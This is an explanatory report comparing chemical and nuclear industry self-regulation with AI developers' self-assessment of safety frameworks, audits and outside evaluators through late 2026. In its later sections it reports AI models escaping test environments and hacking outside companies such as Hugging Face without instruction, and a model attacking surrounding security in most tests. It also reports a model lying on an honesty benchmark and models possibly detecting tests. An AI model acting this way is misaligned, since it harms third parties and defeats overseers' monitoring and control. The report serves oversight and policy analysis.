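A dirty company could have had an honest reason to join, since it had not yet made the easy improvements and so had more to learn from other members. But membership also offered protection, because after an accident a company could point to the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. As long as outsiders couldn't tell which members were following the code, the worst member got the same credit as the best. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can make a code less attractive to the companies that least need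 it. King and Lenox looked for signs that clean companies were leaving or dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990, and found none.

### Whether members reduced pollution faster

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using Toxics Release Inventory data for 3,606 plants, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

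Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Neither test showed that the code had helped, though the second could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that public pressure and more efficient production were the main causes of the decline. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to companies that had not signed it.

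Because companies supply the inventory's figures themselves, members that reported more carefully than other companies would have looked dirtier than they were.

Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were the most likely to join, the code would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data up to 2001. When a company joins, all its plants become members. Pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead it to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The researchers could then compare such plants with similar plants outside the code.

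They found no reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants. In several versions of the calculation, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than at comparable plants, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress. Their final estimate was a 15.9 percent increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution. The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another, which could be wrong if Dow responded by moving dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, or by using cleaner technology at both.

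Members may have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on how researchers adjust for which companies joined. An accident can wreck a company's own plant, so members may have had more reason to follow the code's advice on accidents than on emissions.

### What outside certification added

By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the code, up from 13 percent in 1988, so the code added little to what companies already had to do. That year the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain the new system in a draft paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete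 their first audits. Accredited audit firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible average effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants, reports no significant effect on accidents either.

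The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them. They did not set a limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. Certification may also have needed more time to have an effect. The 2013 draft contains weak signs that members' emissions fell faster in 2009 and 2010, but the deep recession around that time may have affected members and non-members differently.

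The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut emissions more than other plants, though those plants had chosen certification and so may have been keener to improve. The draft also counts only companies that stayed in Responsible Care and obtained a certificate, so it can't show whether the new rule drove out companies that expected to fail, which would have been a separate benefit.

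### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It is a non-profit whose board consists mainly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied it as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, 26 companies ran 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

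1. A team of about 20 people studies the plant's records for two weeks. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other operators for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It watches people at work and sees how control-room crews handle exercises on a simulator.
3. The team writes its report and goes through it with INPO's president. The plant gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5.
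4. At a yearly conference, the president meets the chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
5. The operators' insurer looks at the grades and charges the best plants lower premiums.
6. The plant plans its repairs, and INPO follows them up. It can also arrange for other operators to lend the plant experts.

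About 40 percent of plants had a rating of 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

INPO has since changed its review routine, according to its own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. Full reviews by 18 to 25 people now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four, to which INPO adds more people if a plant's record is worse. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor each plant's data. A plant with a good grade now gets less scrutiny on site, which saves effort if the grade is right but makes a mistaken grade more dangerous.

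If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. When its inspectors notice a breach of federal rules, INPO first tells the company to report it. If the company doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested these powers. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The plant stopped only when the NRC ordered it to shut, years after INPO first reported the problems. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

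### How much safer INPO made nuclear plants

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main independent account of INPO's early years. After well over a hundred interviews, Rees concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the companies' dependence on each other, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

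Plant performance also improved. The National Commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer by 2011 and that plants were running more efficiently. INPO itself reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows at the end of 2024. But it also reports that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level.

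These trends can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US nuclear operator belongs to it, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemical companies instead. Government regulation changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and greater enforcement after the accident. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Rees's interviews help explain how INPO influenced managers, but people who worked on a reform may overestimate what it achieved.

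INPO does not publish plants' grades or reports, and members are not allowed to share the reports, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate or a false-assurance rate for its inspections. With the old grades, researchers could check whether plants graded 1 later had fewer accidents and shutdowns than plants graded 3.

People who live near a plant can't see its grade either. The Nation traces much of the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify faults at particular plants, and INPO's reports would have helped them. INPO replies that staff speak frankly only because they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. That is plausible, since a worker who expects to be quoted in a lawsuit will probably say less, but INPO could keep workers' statements private and still publish each plant's grade. However, publishing grades would give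 companies more reason to argue over them, and inspectors might become reluctant to give low ones.

### What the nuclear code had that the chemical code lacked

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed compliance | The company itself | A visiting team that included competitors' staff |
| What other chief executives learned | Mainly what companies reported about themselves | Every plant's grade |
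| Main sanction | Expulsion from a trade association | Higher premiums and possible loss of insurance |
| Government's part | No regulator backed the code | The NRC could shut a plant |

The chemical association had never expelled a member, and every US nuclear operator has remained in INPO since it began. But expulsion would hurt a nuclear company much more. The operators' insurer requires them to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from someone else, and the National Commission expected the insurer to consider cancelling the cover of any company that left.

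Both industries used peer pressure. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could pressure weaker ones, and the National Commission credited this for what it regarded as Responsible Care's success. The pollution studies give little support to the view that the program succeeded. One likely reason is that chemical executives had no independent grades to discuss, so a company that rated itself generously could avoid much of the embarrassment.

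Nuclear companies also shared more of the cost of failure. A bad accident at any chemical plant hurt the whole industry's reputation, but nuclear operators also help to pay for damage at each other's plants, because they insure them through a company they own together. There were also far fewer nuclear companies, and regulation limited competition between them in INPO's early years, which made it easier to lend staff to a struggling plant.

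The chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it could serve them by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. INPO tries to avoid this conflict of interest by not campaigning for nuclear power. The National Commission found a similar conflict in the oil industry, where the main lobbying group also wrote the safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

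The regulator may have mattered most. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and Peach Bottom suggests that INPO needed the NRC. Electric utilities had no such pressure when they persuaded the government to let them manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam holding the ash failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. But a regulator in the background helps only if it checks companies' claims. In 1996 the watchdog group POGO reported that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that nuclear operators said they had made.

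## How AI developers have judged their own compliance

Chemical companies wrote the Responsible Care code and then assessed themselves against it. AI developers do much the same with their safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks contain more definite rules than the chemical code did, such as a capability level at which the developer must add safeguards. But the developer still decides what the rules mean and whether its model has reached that level.

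### From test results to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. It covers harm that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research. Each capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

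| Step | What OpenAI does | What OpenAI has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the framework applies | Includes any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold | What counts as plausible |
| Test the model | Runs automated tests and sometimes asks experts to investigate further | Which tests resemble a real attack, and which scores are a warning |
| Compare the results with the threshold | Gives the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Whether the evidence as a whole, and not just the scores, shows the capability |
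| Choose safeguards | Lists the ways harm could happen and a safeguard for each | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Approve the release | Top management accepts or rejects the group's advice | Whether the advice is right |
| Publish a report | Releases the results and its reasons | What to leave out to protect trade secrets or safety |

OpenAI uses its own judgement at every step. Some judgement is unavoidable, because nobody can list in advance everything a future model might do, and a score on a hacking test can't show whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital. But the people who make these judgements also lead the company that wants to release the model.

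A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decisions, and any employee can report a suspected violation. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports but doesn't promise to publish its findings. It may also bring in outside testers if it thinks a model needs them. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

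It is disputed whether OpenAI still has the staff who do this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity rule

An outsider can tell whether a company has broken a clear rule by comparing the rule with what the company did. If the rule is vague and the company reads it in its own favour, the outsider also needs the authority to settle what the rule means. A company that rewrites the rule can comply with the new version while doing less than it once promised.

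OpenAI's dispute is about what a rule means. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it passed the warning levels on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on a computer network, while the previous version completed 8. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

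For such a model, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model does something harmful, such as sabotaging research, without a malicious user telling it to. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a report on the safeguards for internal use.

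OpenAI argued that it did not need these safeguards yet. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant the rule to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53, which makes such frameworks binding. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "confident in our compliance" and that neither its tests nor its experts had found long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was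 an investigation.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it mentions long-range autonomy when describing a risk right next to the disputed rule. But the rule itself does not make long-range autonomy a condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its case in a safeguards report instead of deciding that the rule did not apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from April 2025, also said that the rule "probably" covered any model with High cyber capability. The critics' reading therefore seems more natural, but the wording was not perfectly clear even before the dispute began.

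OpenAI also admits that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, on which its narrower condition depends, and that it relied on substitutes. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

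OpenAI assumed the worst about hacking ability when its tests could not rule it out. It did not do the same for autonomy, where that assumption would have required safeguards it lacked.

### Google's updated model and xAI's honesty limit

The best summary of the disputes at other companies is *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher, a critic, wrote it for the Midas Project, which also made the allegation against OpenAI.

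In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations, and that these showed the model was fit for release.

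Seven days after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published a separate report on it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, in which case Google's first answer was wrong. That is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. A company can also raise a model's score by giving it more time to work on each problem.

Whichever model Google used, a jump from 31 to 85 percent looks like a material increase in performance. Google may still have kept its promise if it ran the additional evaluations before the launch, because the rule Gallagher quotes requires an evaluation but doesn't require Google to publish it. Outsiders can't check whether Google ran them without seeing the results.

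xAI's rule was much clearer. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

This makes some sense, since a programmer asking for help with a bug is unlikely to ask the kind of question in MASK. Gallagher replies that a coding model often acts on its own, which could make dishonesty more dangerous. In any case, xAI had written the rule only a week earlier and could have exempted coding models. If it did not, it clearly broke its own rule.

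xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just below the limit. In Gujarat, pollution readings that clustered just below the legal limit were a sign that auditors had made them up. A single score can't show such a pattern, and xAI may simply have trained the model until it passed. That would be a legitimate response to the rule if the model became more honest in general, but not if it only became better at the test.

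### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

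Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could force Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept going. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

His account is valuable because outsiders rarely hear about such pressure from someone so close to the decisions. But he was defending the new policy, which gave him a reason to emphasise the faults of the old one. The pressure he describes resembles the pressure on German banks, whose default estimates were too low where a higher estimate would have required them to hold more capital. A softer policy could make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission would have weaker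 consequences.

Gallagher sees the change as part of a wider retreat. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find the company compliant.

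The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors would not keep funding a company whose safety promises reduced their returns. Kaplan's explanation is consistent with that prediction, although he blames competitors rather than investors. A company could also drop the promise for honest reasons if it believes a pause would only let less careful rivals take the lead.

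### Scoring companies from what they publish

Each of these disputes concerns one company and one rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

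| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking content as made by AI | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

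OpenAI had the highest overall score in the study at 83 percent, Apple had the lowest at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The study also scored companies on how well they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score for protecting weights depends on which figure is used for the software company Palantir, which scores 0 percent in one part of the study and 100 percent in another.

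The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company with excellent security gets no points if it keeps the details secret, which it may do to avoid helping thieves, while a company with poor security could score well by publishing an impressive description. The study is therefore not an independent check like those researchers made using loan defaults or unannounced pollution readings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing evidence, but they argue that companies that make public promises should also show how they keep them.

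Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies that do not make audio or images automatically got full marks for labelling them, though the eight that do averaged 84 percent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues also compared some companies' claims with the scores they had given them. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information because it publishes the capabilities and limits of its models, but the researchers gave points only for information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The White House had never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so companies could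 choose a definition that suited them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert opinion. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, research and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

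| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked in the bottom four. They may have worse safeguards, or the experts may have had less evidence of good ones. The experts also chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

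Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny. This is a fair objection to a low mark for missing controls that customers could add, though customers could also remove controls. It does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

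The index's specific criticisms are more useful than its grades. Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause. It recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. If so, the release of Grok Code Fast 1 above the honesty limit may have been a predictable result of how xAI makes decisions.

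### Failures that companies disclosed

Companies have also disclosed their own serious failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models had also breached a second company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and blamed an independent testing company's mistake in setting up the test.

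OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that they had been running the models without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that it had reduced the safeguards to test the full extent of the models' hacking ability. That is a reasonable aim, since a test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to attack anything. But it meant that OpenAI depended heavily on the barriers around the test, and the models got past them and targeted Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do.

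These disclosures concern far more serious failures than the missing paperwork that companies usually reported under EPA's Audit Policy, and they probably hurt the developers' reputations, so they are evidence of candour. But some of the victims were outside companies that could have gone public themselves, and Hugging Face did disclose the attack. According to Gioino, OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. A company can disclose only the failures it notices, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of the number of incidents.

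Another disclosure from July is in some ways better evidence, because it concerned an internal problem that OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that a limited number of staff could use. The model failed in new ways that the tests before its internal release had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

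The incidents also show that the risk covered by the rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was not remote. In February OpenAI had judged that it did not yet need the stronger safeguards for internal use, and by July its models were causing harm from inside the company. The February judgement may still have been right, because at least one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was newer and unreleased, and a test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment".

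OpenAI tightened its controls after the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI now halts any process that causes a security alert unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. It also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, which it considered out of date for models that can hack on their own. But in September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

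### The first model OpenAI rated Critical

OpenAI acknowledged that its next major model, Astra, could be dangerous, although the pressure that Karnofsky described should lead companies to deny such dangers. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

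The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of the work. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run and much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

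It is unclear whether this satisfied the framework. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level of capability. If it had applied the same approach to Astra, the rule on halting development would have taken effect by August 7. OpenAI may already have specified the necessary safeguards internally, but its published framework did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell.

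By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had separate systems to detect misuse. Another OpenAI test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none.

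These results suggest a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests and decided which scores were good enough. Astra might also have behaved well because it detected the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The safeguards for internal use now include alignment testing and close monitoring of the model's behaviour.

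## Outside checks on AI developers as of December 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and five other companies promised to have an independent auditor check their safety controls. OpenAI and Anthropic also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. No US law requires this, so what outsiders can see still depends mainly on what each company agrees to show them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that build advanced models should set up four layers of checks:

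- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both groups of checkers, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

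The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
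| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 will have kept its promise even if the audit takes three years. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could spend that month learning how the company works, but the company will be writing the standards while paying the auditor who will apply them.

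Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that skipped an audit would face no penalty under the accord, though lying to investors about the audit might break other laws. Trump also said he might set up a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

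Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same, but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text allows for later laws but contains no commitment to pass any.

The December deadlines make the accord easier to check. Outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is, whereas they can argue for months about whether a safeguard was "sufficient".

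### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access close to that of an employee. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

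METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR relies on donations and also accepts free use of companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can see confidential material only with Anthropic's permission.

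Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. Accenture helps businesses use Anthropic's models, which gives it a commercial interest in the models' reputation.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged tests for several abilities and behaviors, including hacking, deception and working alone for long periods. Such tests can show what a model does, but they reveal little about whether the company follows its own rules.

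In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a few months' delay could matter, because by then customers may already be using the model, or OpenAI may have replaced it.

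### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can add to a self-assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from models the company had by July 15. Anthropic rated the risk that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm. It also considers a model very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that nobody has noticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic relies partly on monitoring and technical barriers to limit the damage. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this review is not independent because Claude is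 Anthropic's own model.

On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

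METR therefore agreed with the rating but rejected much of the argument for it. This matters because models keep improving. If a model is safe only because it is weak, its successor may not be safe, and Anthropic would then need the safeguards that METR doubted.

The reviewers saw a version of the report that included examples withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they knew about the examples only because Anthropic had written them down.

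This review was a much lighter check than the new arrangement allows. Jurkovic and colleagues began before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and they relied solely on its internal report. They could find weak reasoning in the report but could not check whether its facts were right or whether Anthropic had left something out. Anthropic could also have blocked the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

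METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May, when it examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing, and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

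METR would probably have disagreed with the February conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscounted answer is a small error, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and one answer can matter in a small survey.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build their successors, capabilities could grow faster than a company can develop safeguards. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk.

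Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

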